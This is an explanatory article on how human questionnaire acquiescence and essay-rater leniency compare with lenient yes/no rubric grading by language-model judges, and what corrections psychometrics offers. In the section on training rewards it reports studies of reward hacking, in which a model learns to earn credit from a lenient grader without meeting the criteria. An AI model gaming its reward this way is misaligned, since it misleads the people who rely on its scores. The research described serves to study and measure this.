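# Human acquiescence and rater leniency as a model for lenient grading by language models

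## Questionnaires, human raters and yes/no grading by language models

Acquiescence is a tendency to answer "yes" or "agree" to a question regardless of its content. Leniency is a rater's tendency to give better scores than other raters, or than a correct answer key, for the same work; its opposite is severity. Psychologists know acquiescence mainly from questionnaires and leniency mainly from the marking of essays and other performances. Psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, has tools for detecting and correcting both. Large language models (LLMs) now grade a lot of text, much of it written by other language models. They often grade by answering yes or no to one requirement at a time, and many answer yes when the work fails the requirement. This seems to resemble human acquiescence and leniency, so the tools developed for people might also work for language models.

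### A survey respondent

A questionnaire consists of items. An item is one question or statement to which a respondent gives one answer. A psychologist who wants to measure sociability might write this one:

> I enjoy meeting new people.
> (1) strongly disagree (2) disagree (3) neither (4) agree (5) strongly agree

Agreeing with this item indicates more sociability, so the item is forward-keyed. A matching reverse-keyed item could be "I would rather spend an evening alone than in a group", where agreeing indicates less sociability. To put both items on the same scale, the psychologist subtracts each answer to the reverse-keyed item from 6, so a 5 becomes a 1.

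A respondent who ticks "agree" next to almost anything scores 4 and 4 on two forward-keyed items, an average of 4, and looks sociable. On one forward-keyed and one reverse-keyed item, the same person scores 4 and 6 − 4 = 2, an average of 3, which is the midpoint of the scale. A person who really is sociable agrees with the forward-keyed statement, disagrees with the reverse-keyed one, and still averages 4. Using equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items is called balanced keying, and it makes agreement for its own sake cancel out of the score.

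In *Response Biases*, a set of lecture slides on psychological measurement, Newsom (2025) calls reverse-worded items the most common remedy for acquiescence. He adds that the bias cancels fully only if the regular and reversed items match in magnitude as well as in number. The slides also use the older terms "yea-saying" for indiscriminate agreement and "nay-saying" for its opposite. Yea-saying shifts scores, and it can also make items worded in the same direction look more closely related than they are, because it raises agreement with all of them.

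The psychologist in this example has no answer key, since nobody can mark agreement with "I enjoy meeting new people" as wrong. But the psychologist can identify yea-sayers because they agree with both a statement and something close to its opposite.

### A rater with a scoring guide

An essay rater judges someone else's work. Suppose a grading guide for a history essay divides 20 points among the thesis, the use of evidence and other criteria. One teacher gives an essay 14 and another gives it 17. If the second teacher's marks average about three points higher when both grade the same large set of essays, the second teacher is lenient relative to the first. There may be no correct mark beyond what experienced raters tend to agree on.

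Guides of this kind can be detailed. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning in German law, uses one with 100 raw points, 90 of which go to the steps of a prescribed form of argument: raising the legal question, defining the terms, applying them to the facts, and concluding. A language model does the main grading, and several human graders mark a subset of the answers to check it.

Such a guide is usually called a rubric. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the term to educational measurement and sort rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgment, and an analytic rubric yields a separate score for each dimension of quality. An atomic rubric breaks quality down into minimal yes/no propositions, so the grader decides "whether" rather than "how much". Essay raters mostly work with holistic and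 analytic rubrics. Much of the grading by language models uses atomic rubrics, and some people who study human exams also favor them. *SoK* (2026), on the grading of open-text legal answers, recommends yes/no criteria that a human examiner writes or reviews and a model then applies.

### A language model with one criterion

An LLM grader, or LLM judge, is a large language model that scores a text against stated criteria. A rubric criterion is one requirement in a scoring guide, which the grader marks as met or not met. In *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), professionals in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting wrote tasks like those they might give a junior colleague, each with roughly 15 to 60 criteria. One chemistry criterion requires the response to give the pH of a neutralised mixture as 9.05, give or take 0.05. The grader receives the response and the criterion, without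 the original task, and an instruction that ends "Only answer Yes or No." Models that do not reason before answering return only that one word. The choice of answer words had some effect, since keeping the question the same but asking for "True or False" or "1 or 0" did worse by 2.2% and 4.5% respectively.

Researchers check a grader's verdict against a gold label, the verdict they treat as correct. Gold labels come from experts or from the way the test material was built (deleting the required sentence from a response, for example, ensures that the criterion is unmet). Wang and colleagues' experts answered yes or no to every criterion, and when two further experts relabelled 1,127 of the cases, agreement was close to complete (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.912, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*,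 had two groups label 2,458 cases independently. The groups agreed on 90.4%, and a recheck against the evidence settled the rest. Essay raters usually agree less than this, but the high agreement is partly due to selection, since Peng's team first removed about 6% of the criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, including those that depended on taste.

Their paper opens with an example of a wrong "yes", condensed from a real case. A user asks an AI coding assistant to open a file and paste a secret key. The assistant declines, explaining that its workspace has a strict rule against exposing secrets. That rule came from hidden instructions that the assistant had been told not to mention. The criterion is whether the assistant avoided quoting or paraphrasing the hidden instructions. The gold label is no, but the LLM grader answered yes, citing the assistant's refusal to reveal secrets.

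A single verdict isn't enough to tell what kind of mistake this is. The grader may lean towards yes on any question, it may have given credit for a refusal that was appropriate, or it may have missed the sentence that mattered.

### The comparison

| | Survey respondent | Essay rater | LLM grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | A person | A person, often trained | A language model |
| What is judged | The respondent's own traits or opinions | Someone else's essay | Someone else's text, often another model's output |
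| What "yes" means | "This statement is true of me" | Usually no yes as such; a high mark means "this is good work" | "This text meets this criterion" |
| Does a correct answer exist? | Usually none that others can check | Partly: the guide, and the consensus of raters | Usually: the gold label |

An LLM grader resembles a survey respondent in the form of its answer and an essay rater in what it judges. Researchers have borrowed names from research on both. *Judging the Judges* (2024) models a "leniency bias" in LLM graders, and Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) call much the same pattern "agreeableness" in *Beyond Consensus*.

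Acquiescence and leniency predict different grades when a rubric contains negative criteria, which describe faults. A response loses points for a yes on a negative criterion instead of earning them. The grading instructions in *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, state several times that "met" on such a criterion means the response has the problem and should lose points for it. A yea-sayer would answer yes to both kinds of criteria, and so would be generous on the ordinary ones and harsh on the negative ones. A lenient rater would answer yes to the ordinary criteria and no to the negative ones. Negative criteria are the closest equivalent in grading to reverse-keyed questionnaire items, but the match isn't exact because a response can have a merit and a fault at once.

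### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Because gold labels exist, anyone can count a grader's errors of each kind. Here are 1,000 invented verdicts:

| | Truly met | Truly unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Grader says "met" | 864 | 75 |
| Grader says "not met" | 36 | 25 |
| Total | 900 | 100 |

The true-positive rate, the share of truly met criteria that the grader marks as met, is 864 / 900, or 96%. The true-negative rate, the share of truly unmet criteria that it marks as not met, is 25 / 100, or 25%. These numbers are invented, but Jain and colleagues found rates of about this size for LLM graders of feedback on student programs.

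The problem does not show up in overall accuracy. The grader in the table is right 889 times in 1,000, but a grader that always answered "met" would be right 900 times. Graders with similar accuracy can also make different errors, and some LLM graders are stricter than people. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared an LLM grader with human annotators on answers to legal questions and found that they agreed on 88.3% of them, almost the figure in the table. Answers that people accepted and the grader rejected made up 10.8% of the total, while answers that people rejected and the grader accepted made up only 0.9%. The grader's true-positive rate works out at 85% and its true-negative rate at 97%.

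### Where the verdicts go

The most visible use is in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. In rubric-based benchmarks, a model's score is the share of criteria it meets, usually weighted by importance. A lenient grader inflates low scores more than high ones, which narrows the gaps between models. If one model truly meets 60% of the criteria and another 80%, the grader in the table would report 88% and 92%, a gap of about 4 points instead of 20. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the limiting case, in which a grader that calls every response correct reports 100% whatever the true score is.

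The same paper points out that whether a grader inflates or deflates a score depends partly on the model's true accuracy. A grader that wrongly accepts 30% of bad responses and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones overstates accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when the true figure is above 75%. Above that level, most of the grader's mistakes are false rejections, because there are few bad responses left to accept. An inflated score is therefore not a reliable sign of a lenient grader, and a deflated score doesn't rule leniency out.

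Yes/no verdicts are also used to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce responses like those that earned more. For mathematics or code, a program can often check the answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) extends the method to questions with no single checkable answer by basing the reward on rubric criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes the common recipe, in which an LLM grader goes through the criteria for a prompt and the weighted share it marks as met becomes the reward. If the criteria are worth 5, 3 and 2 points, a response that meets the 5-point and 2-point criteria earns 0.7. If the grader wrongly marks the 3-point criterion as met too, the reward rises to 1.0, and actually meeting that criterion would not increase it.

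The danger is reward hacking, where a model learns to collect reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and science questions with a weak LLM grader and tracked its progress with three stronger ones. The weak grader's reward kept rising while the stronger graders' scores levelled off. At each checkpoint, the team measured the share of criteria newly credited by the weak grader that all three stronger graders rejected. That share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. When a better grader supplied the reward, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

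*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026), however, gives evidence that a less accurate grader need not produce a worse model. It compares graders to teaching assistants, arguing that a student whose assistant misgrades 30% of the homework may learn as much as one whose assistant misgrades 10%. The team trained small models with a dozen graders that varied widely in quality. Models trained with one cheap grader had average scores within about one point of the best result in each comparison, on a 100-point scale. But some graders clearly harmed the models, and not all of these graders were very poor. Training with the grader that agreed least with the reference, a set of three frontier models, left the smallest model below its untrained score and shortened its answers to about one token, roughly a single word. Another grader agreed with the reference on 77%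 of verdicts on the harder medical tasks, nearly as often as the successful cheap grader (79%), yet models of all three sizes trained with it ended below their untrained scores. The team could not explain why.

These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. On an outside medical benchmark, Mahmoud's weakly graded model improved, then lost a quarter of its gain, so training with a lenient grader can help a model even if the grader's scores overstate the improvement. The training method matters too. Both teams used one that scores each response relative to other responses to the same prompt, so unearned credit given equally to all of them cancels out. Unearned credit does harm when only some responses receive it, because a model can learn to write responses that do. For training, a grader that says yes too often to all kinds of responses is therefore probably less of a problem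 than one whose wrong yeses follow a pattern.

In a release check, leniency is a problem even when the grader is equally lenient with everything. Jain and colleagues consider developers who must decide every few weeks whether to switch their application to a newly released model, and Peng and colleagues note that a verdict may also be used for monitoring or filtering. A release check exists to find rare failures, and a grader with a true-negative rate of 25% misses three in four of them.

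### The question

*Judging the Judges* gave an early, simple formula for the idea that LLM graders are yea-sayers. It assumes that the grader applies the criteria correctly with some probability, and otherwise answers "correct" at a fixed rate whatever the response contains. The invented table above fits a grader that applies the criterion 21% of the time and says yes in 95% of the remaining cases, much as a bored survey respondent might. But the formula has two adjustable numbers and the table contains two rates, so the formula can fit almost any grader that does better than chance. A grader that read every response carefully but accepted half-finished work could produce the same table.

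The right remedy for a lenient LLM grader depends on whether its leniency is the same kind of thing as human yea-saying. If the grader tends to say yes regardless of content, balanced keying cancels the bias. If it is generous towards the work, balanced keying doesn't help, because it will be generous on the reversed criteria too. Such a grader is more like a lenient essay rater, and its leniency has to be corrected using other raters or gold labels. If the grader can't tell a met criterion from an unmet one, making it say yes less often only replaces wrong acceptances with wrong rejections.

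## The evidence that people agree regardless of content

Acquiescence is the difference between the answer a person gives and the answer the same person would give if they weren't drawn to "agree" regardless of content. Agreement alone doesn't demonstrate it, because someone who agrees with "I enjoy meeting new people" may simply enjoy meeting new people. Nobody can observe how that person would have answered without the tendency to agree, so researchers mostly ask the same thing in two ways and compare the answers. Critics have objected since the 1960s that the two versions didn't mean the same thing.

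### Acquiescence and other answering habits

Suppose a sociable person who sometimes breaks promises answers four items on a five-point agreement scale. The table gives this person's truthful answers, then the answers they might give under four different habits.

| | I enjoy meeting new people | I would rather spend an evening alone than in a group | I always keep my promises | I sometimes break promises |
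|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful, including real agreement | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Acquiescence | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Social desirability | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Extreme responding | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Careless responding | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Socially desirable responding means picking the answers that make a good impression. Here the respondent lies about promises, and the row of answers is so coherent that only someone who knows the person could spot the lie. An extreme responder agrees and disagrees with the right items but uses only the ends of the scale. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite a finding that women use the end categories more than men do, which was enough to create a spurious link between gender and passive leadership. Henninger and Plieninger (2020), in *Different styles, different times*, treat both acquiescence and extreme responding as traits of the respondent, each a preference for certain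 answer categories regardless of the item's content.

Four of the five rows average 3, the midpoint, and only the acquiescent row averages more. The plain average of someone's answers to a balanced questionnaire, taken before reverse-scoring any items, is therefore a rough measure of acquiescence. Its weakness is that a careless respondent who ticks "agree" all the way down the page produces the same row as an acquiescent one.

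"Acquiescence" can refer to either of two claims. Suppose a tendency to agree regardless of content raises a person's answer by δ points. The first claim is that the average δ is above zero. The second is that δ differs between people and that these differences persist over time and across topics. Either claim could be true without the other. If everyone had a δ of 0.5, a poll would overstate how many people hold a belief, but a psychologist's ranking of people on forward-keyed items would still be correct. If half the population had a δ of +0.5 and the other half −0.5, the poll would be about right, but the ranking would be wrong.

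### From true-false tests to the F scale

The effect appeared in school-style tests before anyone looked for it in personality questionnaires. In *The Use of Covariance Structure Analysis for the Exploration of Acquiescence*, Jordan (1977) begins with Fritz, who in 1927 gave a very hard true-false test with equal numbers of true and false statements. More than 60% of the wrong answers were "true", when about half would be expected from people who didn't know the answers. Others repeated the result with different answer words, and in 1938 Lentz proposed the name "acquiescence".

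Jordan points out that Fritz's result supports only the claim about averages. People habitually say "True or false?" and not "False or true?", and that habit could tilt everyone equally. Lee Cronbach, who wrote the main papers on the subject in the 1940s, tested the other claim by giving each person a bias score, such as the number of "true" answers minus the number of "false" ones. He then checked whether the score was reliable, for instance whether the score on one half of the test predicted the score on the other half. He used the term "response set" for any consistent tendency to answer differently than one would if the same content came in another form. He regarded response sets mainly as a nuisance. They were strongest when items were difficult or ambiguous (a student who knows every answer doesn't need to guess "true"), and he recommended clearer items and multiple-choice questions.

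The F scale showed how badly acquiescence could affect a personality questionnaire. Theodor Adorno and colleagues published it in *The Authoritarian Personality* (1950) as a measure of fascist leanings, and researchers went on to correlate it with many other variables. Every item was forward-keyed. The team had also written reverse-keyed items, but dropped them during revision because they correlated poorly with the total score. Acquiescence would produce those poor correlations, because it raises the correlations among forward-keyed items and lowers their correlations with reverse-keyed ones. On a mostly forward-keyed scale, the routine practice of dropping items that correlate poorly with the total therefore removes the items that would have revealed acquiescence.

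In the 1950s several groups gave people both the original F scale and a reversed version. Chapman and Bock reanalysed nine of these studies in 1958. By Jordan's account, content explained 36–52% of the reliable differences in scores on the original scale, acquiescence explained 18–39%, and the overlap between the two explained the rest. Another team had trouble finding students who scored high on the original items and also firmly rejected the reversals. Students who endorsed the originals most strongly answered the reversed items more or less at random. Some of that may be due to tone, since the original items were sweeping and full of clichés and the reversals were cautious. Still, the scale has a serious problem, because a high score can come from authoritarian conviction or from a tendency to agree with anything.

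In 1960, Couch and Keniston named people who tend to agree regardless of content "yeasayers" and those who tend to disagree "naysayers". By then, researchers had come to treat the tendency to agree as a personality variable rather than a nuisance. The same year, *Acquiescence and the Factorial Interpretation of the MMPI* (1960) applied the criticism to the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a widely used clinical questionnaire. In the published analyses, the more of a scale's items counted "true" towards its score, the more strongly that scale tended to reflect the largest dimension in the data. Four of the correlations between the two were above 0.85. Readiness to say "true" therefore looked like a major part of what the inventory measured. But many of its items describe undesirable things, so saying "true" often means admitting to a problem, and the correlations can't distinguish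 yeasayers from people who are unwell or unusually frank.

### Rorer's objection

In 1965 the psychologist Leonard Rorer attacked the whole idea in "The Great Response-Style Myth". The core of the argument, as its opponent Ray (2005), in *Acquiescent Response Tendency*, reports it, can be laid out in four steps:

1. If yea-saying is a trait, it belongs to the person and not to the questionnaire. A yeasayer should say yes on an attitude scale, a personality inventory and a true-false test alike.
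2. Measures of acquiescence built from different items should therefore put people in much the same order, which is to say that they should correlate.
3. They barely do.
4. So there is no general readiness to agree, and researchers can go on using scales keyed in one direction.

Milton Rokeach, whose Dogmatism scale counted agreement with every item as dogmatic, argued that agreeing with a statement and its supposed opposite is not always yea-saying. A thoughtful person can agree both that traditions deserve respect and that they should be questioned.

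Ray grants Rokeach's point but thinks it misses what matters. If respondents don't treat two items as opposites, the scale's author has made a mistake that only a balanced scale can reveal. Against Rorer, Ray answers that measures of acquiescence do sometimes correlate, and that no one can yet predict when, so it is prudent to balance every scale. These are good arguments for balanced scales but much weaker evidence that yeasayers exist.

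The inference to the last step is also weaker than it looks, because a tendency to agree that affected only one questionnaire would still spoil its scores, even though it would not be a trait.

By the late 1990s there were enough studies to average their results and test whether measures of acquiescence really fail to correlate. Between sets of items on different subjects, answered on the same occasion, the mean correlation was 0.34 for agree/disagree questions, 0.37 for true/false questions and 0.16 for yes/no questions. These correlations are low, but they understate the connection because each measure is noisy. Agreement with a large and varied set of statements has a reliability of about 0.65. If both measures were that reliable, a correlation of 0.34 would correspond to about 0.52 between the underlying tendencies. For yes/no questions, the format of most rubric criteria, the same calculation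 gives only about 0.25.

People's tendency to acquiesce is fairly stable over months but less so over years. Their acquiescence scores correlated at about 0.75 with their scores a month later, 0.67 after four months and 0.35 after four years. Evidence from within a single sitting is mixed. *Heritability of acquiescence bias and item keying response style* reports that Weijters and colleagues divided one survey into five successive parts and found acquiescence equally present in all five. Other researchers found that people acquiesce more similarly on items that are close together, so part of the tendency may be temporary.

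So most of what makes a person agree on a given questionnaire doesn't carry over to the next one, but some of it does, which Rorer denied.

Another defense of the trait was that its measures correlated poorly because they measured different things. Messick (1966), in *The Psychology of Acquiescence*, distinguished a tendency to agree when at a loss for an answer from a tendency to accept many kinds of characteristics as true of oneself. Someone with only the accepting tendency would say yes to "I am calm" and to "I am nervous", but no to "I am not calm". Jordan tested a version of this distinction on 199 students in New York, using items that varied in both keying and negation. The agreeing tendency was strong, but the accepting tendency was small and, contrary to prediction, unrelated to impulsiveness or fast responding. If that result is typical, the distinction can't explain many of the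 low correlations.

### How far the average answer shifts

None of this affects the claim about averages, which has always had the better evidence. In perhaps the purest demonstration, experimenters asked no question and told people to guess which answers the experimenter had in mind. People guessed "agree" much more often than "disagree", even though there was no content to agree with.

With real questions, researchers have measured the shift in several ways:

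| Design | Number of studies | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare agreement with a statement and disagreement with its opposite | 10 | 52% agree, 42% disagree with the opposite |
| Compare agreement with a statement and choosing the same view from two options | 8 | 14 points higher for agreement |
| Ask the same people about a statement and its reversal | 7 | 22% agree with both, 10% disagree with both |

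These results suggest an average effect of about 10 percentage points. In the first design, the gap between the two wordings includes the shift twice, because yea-saying raises apparent belief under one wording and lowers it under the other. If the two shifts are equal in size, each wording is off by about 5 points.

The last row of the table is also relevant to Rokeach's complaint. If the pairs were badly matched, some people could agree with both statements, but others could reject both, and there is no general reason to expect twice as many people to agree with both as to reject both.

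The most extensive recent experiments concern political beliefs. Hill and Roberts (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, correct one finding of their 2023 paper and stand by the rest. The 2023 paper covered 53 questions in six surveys in the United States and China. For each question, respondents saw at random either the original claim ("Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump") or its negation. Without acquiescence, the share answering "true" to the claim should equal the share answering "false" to the negation. The share answering "true" to the claim was higher on all but one question.

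Some of the gaps were very large. Asked directly, 64% of respondents said that the FBI director had alerted Congress to new emails on Hillary Clinton's server shortly before the 2016 election, but the figure was 22% under the negated wording. Even a modest gap can double the estimate for a rare belief. The share who thought that ordinary people sometimes need to be "a little violent" to make sure votes are counted correctly was 24% under one wording and 12% under the other. Paying people for correct answers to factual questions did not remove the effect.

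Loosely worded negations do not seem to explain the bias. Hill and Roberts looked separately at 35 questions where the two versions differed by little more than the word "not", and found slightly more bias there (8.9 points on average) than on the looser pairs (7.3). Respondents who overlook the "not" cannot explain the inflated figures for unpopular beliefs either. Someone who rejects the claim about the Pope and misses the "not" in the negated version will answer "false", which counts as believing the claim. When most people reject a claim, this mistake adds believers to the negated version and so makes acquiescence look smaller than it is.

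Careless and dishonest respondents are a bigger worry. The 2023 paper had reported more acquiescence among less educated people, but that result depended on 14 respondents with no recorded education, whose education was coded as −3105 in the data. Without them the relationship reversed, and the most educated appeared to acquiesce most. *Survey quality and acquiescence bias* describes a 2025 repeat of the experiment on the same online platform and on a second panel with better-vetted respondents. Acquiescence again appeared to rise with education on the original platform, but not on the second panel. The average gap between wordings was about 12 points on the platform and 5 on the panel. The paper concludes that the link with education came from inattentive and fraudulent respondents, some of them probably claiming degrees they don't have, and that attention checks alone don't remove these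 respondents. The two pools may differ in other ways too, but more than half of the apparent acquiescence on the original, cheaper platform seems to have come from people who weren't really answering the questions.

### Education and the Big Five

Before that episode, survey researchers had long thought that less educated people acquiesce more. Hill and Roberts cite *The American Voter*, which reported this in 1960. Ray found a hint of the same pattern among 177 students in Sydney. The forward-keyed and reverse-keyed halves of a dogmatism questionnaire were more negatively correlated in third-year students (−0.51) than in first-years (−0.34), though with only 50 to 75 students in each year, the difference could easily be chance.

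Much stronger evidence comes from research on the Big Five, the standard model of personality, which has five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness. Psychologists check the model with factor analysis, which groups questionnaire items by how similarly people answer them. The items should fall into five groups, one per trait. Most of the studies behind the model used students, and in *Quality of survey responses*, Rammstedt asks whether it also holds for people who aren't students.

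Rammstedt analyzed two representative German surveys, of 2,567 and 3,421 people, in which each respondent had answered ten items, one forward-keyed and one reverse-keyed for each Big Five trait. When Rammstedt split the samples by education, the items formed the five expected groups among people who had qualified for university, but not among the rest. *The measurement equivalence of Big-Five factor markers* (2010) describes "textbook-like clarity" among the most educated and a blurry structure at lower levels of education. For example, "is generally trusting" and "tends to find fault with others" should be opposite ends of agreeableness, but among the least educated respondents in the earlier survey, they landed in separate groups.

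Rammstedt then took each person's average answer to the ten items, which measures acquiescence because the items are balanced, and subtracted it from each of that person's answers. The trusting and fault-finding items now fell into one group, with loadings of 0.81 and −0.83 (a loading is roughly an item's correlation with its group). The five traits emerged at every level of education. Subtracting the average does by itself push items towards negative correlations, because each person's ten adjusted answers must add up to zero. But it pushes all pairs of items in the same way, so it can't explain why the items formed the five intended pairs.

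The result holds for a longer questionnaire and, less completely, across countries. In data on 25,509 people from 18 countries, the structure missed the usual standard of fit in 17 countries. It still missed the standard in 8 after the correction for acquiescence, so acquiescence can't be the only problem. The correction also matters for items that don't measure personality. *Psychometric re-evaluation of the locus of control short scale (IE-4)* reports that a German questionnaire on whether people feel in charge of their lives measures a single trait, as long as the analysis allows for acquiescence.

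Education matters a lot here, which is a little surprising because it predicts acquiescence only weakly. The education groups in the German surveys differed by at most 0.3 points in their average answer. In another study by Rammstedt, of about 40,000 people in 22 European countries, education explained about 3% of the differences between individuals. But variation in δ within a group blurs the correlations between items, while a shared shift of any size leaves them unchanged. Jordan found that this variation among the New York students was about twice as large in the group with low verbal ability as in the group with high verbal ability.

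## Detecting and correcting acquiescence in questionnaires

Most methods for measuring or removing acquiescence compare forward-keyed items with reverse-keyed ones. They work if the reversed items are opposites of the forward ones and respondents read them properly, but psychologists can't assume either.

### Balanced keying in numbers

Suppose that a respondent's answers on a five-point scale average 4.2 on the forward-keyed sociability items and 3.0 on the reverse-keyed ones, before any recoding. Let t be the distance of this person's sociability from the midpoint, 3, and let δ again be the effect of yea-saying on each answer. Then:

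> forward average = 3 + t + δ = 4.2
>
> reversed average = 3 − t + δ = 3.0

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one removes δ and leaves 2t = 1.2, so t is 0.6. Adding the lines removes t and leaves 6 + 2δ = 7.2, so δ is also 0.6. The usual formulas do the same thing:

> trait score = (4.2 + (6 − 3.0)) / 2 = 3.6
>
> acquiescence index = (4.2 + 3.0) / 2 − 3 = 0.6

The forward-keyed items alone would have put this person at 4.2, so half of the apparent sociability above the midpoint was yea-saying.

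The formulas assume that the two sets of items are equally strong opposites. This can fail in several ways, for example if the reversed items are easier to agree with. If items like "I sometimes enjoy an evening alone" draw an extra 1.2 points of honest agreement from everyone, the person above isn't a yea-sayer and has a true score of 4.2.

Reversed items may also depend less on the trait than regular items do, which would make the index partly a measure of the trait. If reversed items move only half a point for each point of sociability, a very sociable person (t = 1.2) with no tendency to agree averages 4.2 on the regular items and 2.4 on the reversed ones, which gives an index of 0.3. A very unsociable person (t = −1.2) with no tendency to agree averages 1.8 and 3.6, which gives −0.3.

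Balancing forward and reversed items doesn't fully cancel acquiescence if the two kinds of item provoke different amounts of it. Vigil-Colet, Navarro-González and Morales-Vives (2020), in *To reverse or to not reverse Likert-type items*, found that the reversed items of an aggression questionnaire drew almost twice as much acquiescence as the forward ones (average loadings of 0.34 and 0.18). Yea-sayers would therefore score as slightly less aggressive than they are on that questionnaire. On the six-item exam anxiety scale that Hernández-Dorado, Vigil-Colet and colleagues (2021) analyzed in *Is Correcting for Acquiescence Increasing the External Validity of Personality Test Scores?*, the forward items drew more acquiescence (0.35, compared with 0.28 for the reversed items). Because the direction of the difference varies between questionnaires, a fixed adjustment for reversed items wouldn't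 work.

### Negations and polar opposites

A questionnaire can reverse "I am happy" with its negation, "I am not happy", or its polar opposite, "I am sad". Only the negation is an exact logical reversal. Someone who feels neither happy nor sad can honestly disagree with both "I am happy" and "I am sad", and the acquiescence index will count that as nay-saying. *Acquiescence Bias*, a textbook chapter, gives a subtler example, in which agreeing with "I feel resilient" may not mean the same as disagreeing with "I give up easily".

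The trouble with negations is that people find them hard to process. Nieto, Garrido and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores*, describe a theory of sentence comprehension that predicts how hard. For an introvert, these statements run from easiest to hardest:

1. "I am introverted."
2. "I am extroverted."
3. "I am not introverted."
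4. "I am not extroverted."

The last statement is true of the introvert, but to agree with it, the introvert must first work out that "extroverted" doesn't fit and then that the "not" makes the statement true. In experiments by Swain and colleagues, inconsistent answers became steadily more common in this order.

The choice between negations and opposites also affects what a factor analysis finds. Zhang, Noor and Savalei (2016), in *Examining the Effect of Reverse Worded Items on the Factor Structure*, rewrote an 18-item questionnaire on how much people enjoy thinking, varying how many items were reversed and how. Both changes altered how the items grouped together.

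None of this shows that reversal makes answers less accurate, since nobody knows how happy or introverted the respondents are. Schriesheim and Hill (1981), in *Controlling Acquiescence Response Bias by Item Reversals*, avoided this problem by using 20 items from a leadership questionnaire to write a description of a fictitious manager. 150 business students read the description and answered the same 20 items, so every answer had a correct value. Some students read about a manager who gave subordinates a lot of structure, and others about one who gave little. The items were all positive, all negative or mixed.

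Accuracy differed significantly between the wordings, and Schriesheim and Hill concluded that reversing items to control acquiescence may make answers less accurate. Their experiment resembles grading more than most questionnaire research does, because the students checked statements against a text.

### Why people contradict themselves

When someone agrees with both "I am pleased with myself" and "I am annoyed with myself", yea-saying is only one explanation. Weijters, Baumgartner and Schillewaert, in *Reversed Item Bias*, separate three processes that act at different points in answering a question:

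- **Acquiescence** comes last. The respondent has read the item and thought about it, but prefers the "agree" side of the scale.
- **Carelessness** comes first. After several items worded in one direction, the respondent assumes that the next one runs the same way and misses the reversal.
- **Confirmation bias** acts in between, on memory. A question about being talkative brings talkative moments to mind. The respondent may then answer all the items consistently, but in a way that depends on which one came first.

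Weijters and colleagues measured these processes separately in two surveys, one of 306 British adults on self-esteem and one of 595 American adults on optimism. They measured acquiescence as each person's average answer to items with nothing in common, such as "Fashion is irrelevant" (48 items in the British survey and 16 in the American one). To detect carelessness, they included an item in the American survey with the instruction not to tick any answer, and 4.2% of respondents ticked one. To measure confirmation bias, they randomized whether each respondent saw a forward or a reversed item first.

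The table shows how much of the variation in answers each source explained. The ranges cover forward and reversed items and different item arrangements.

| Source of variation | British survey | American survey |
|---|---|---|
| The trait itself | 62–80% | 49–72% |
| Acquiescence, from unrelated items | 0.3–0.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Carelessness, from the attention check | not measured | 0.2–0.6% |
| Other inconsistency between forward and reversed items | 4–16% | 6–8% |
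| Direction of the first item | about 1% | 0% |
| Everything specific to a single item, including noise | 10–30% | 20–43% |

A general readiness to agree accounted for little of the self-contradiction in these surveys. Noise in the measure of acquiescence can partly explain this in the American survey, where the 16 items had a reliability of only 0.42, but not in the British survey, where the 48 items had a reliability of 0.83 and accounted for even less. The low figures fit the low correlations between measures of acquiescence on different topics, which Rorer had used as evidence against the trait. They may also be low because the items were clear and most people know roughly how they feel about themselves. Weijters and colleagues expect more acquiescence when items are vague or respondents are unsure of their opinions.

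In the British survey, carelessness looks like the better explanation. Unexplained inconsistency made up about 16% of the variation when a block of four items in one direction came before the opposite ones, 7% when the directions alternated, and 4% when other questions separated the items. We would expect this if people stop reading once they think they know what the next items say. The pattern did not appear in the American survey, possibly because so few respondents were careless.

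Weijters and colleagues still recommend scattering the items among unrelated ones, or at least alternating their direction. The drawback is that scattering roughly doubled the variation specific to single items in the British survey.

### Why dropping the reversed items doesn't help

Given these problems, some methodologists advise using only forward-keyed items. Researchers who follow this advice often find that their data fit the expected factor model better and that reliability goes up. This is weak evidence that the questionnaire is better, because acquiescence would produce the same improvement.

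A small calculation shows why. Covariance measures how far two items rise and fall together across respondents. Suppose the trait contributes 0.40 to the covariance between any two forward-keyed items and −0.40 to the covariance between a forward-keyed and a reverse-keyed one. Differences in yea-saying add 0.10 in both cases, since a yea-sayer scores higher on everything:

| Pair of items | From the trait | From acquiescence | Total |
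|---|---|---|---|
| Two forward-keyed items | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| One forward-keyed, one reverse-keyed | −0.40 | 0.10 | −0.30 |

If the items are equally strong, a one-trait model predicts that the totals will be the same size with opposite signs, so it fits badly. After the researcher drops the reversed items, every covariance is 0.50 and the model fits perfectly. It now attributes all 0.50 to the trait, although a fifth of it comes from acquiescence.

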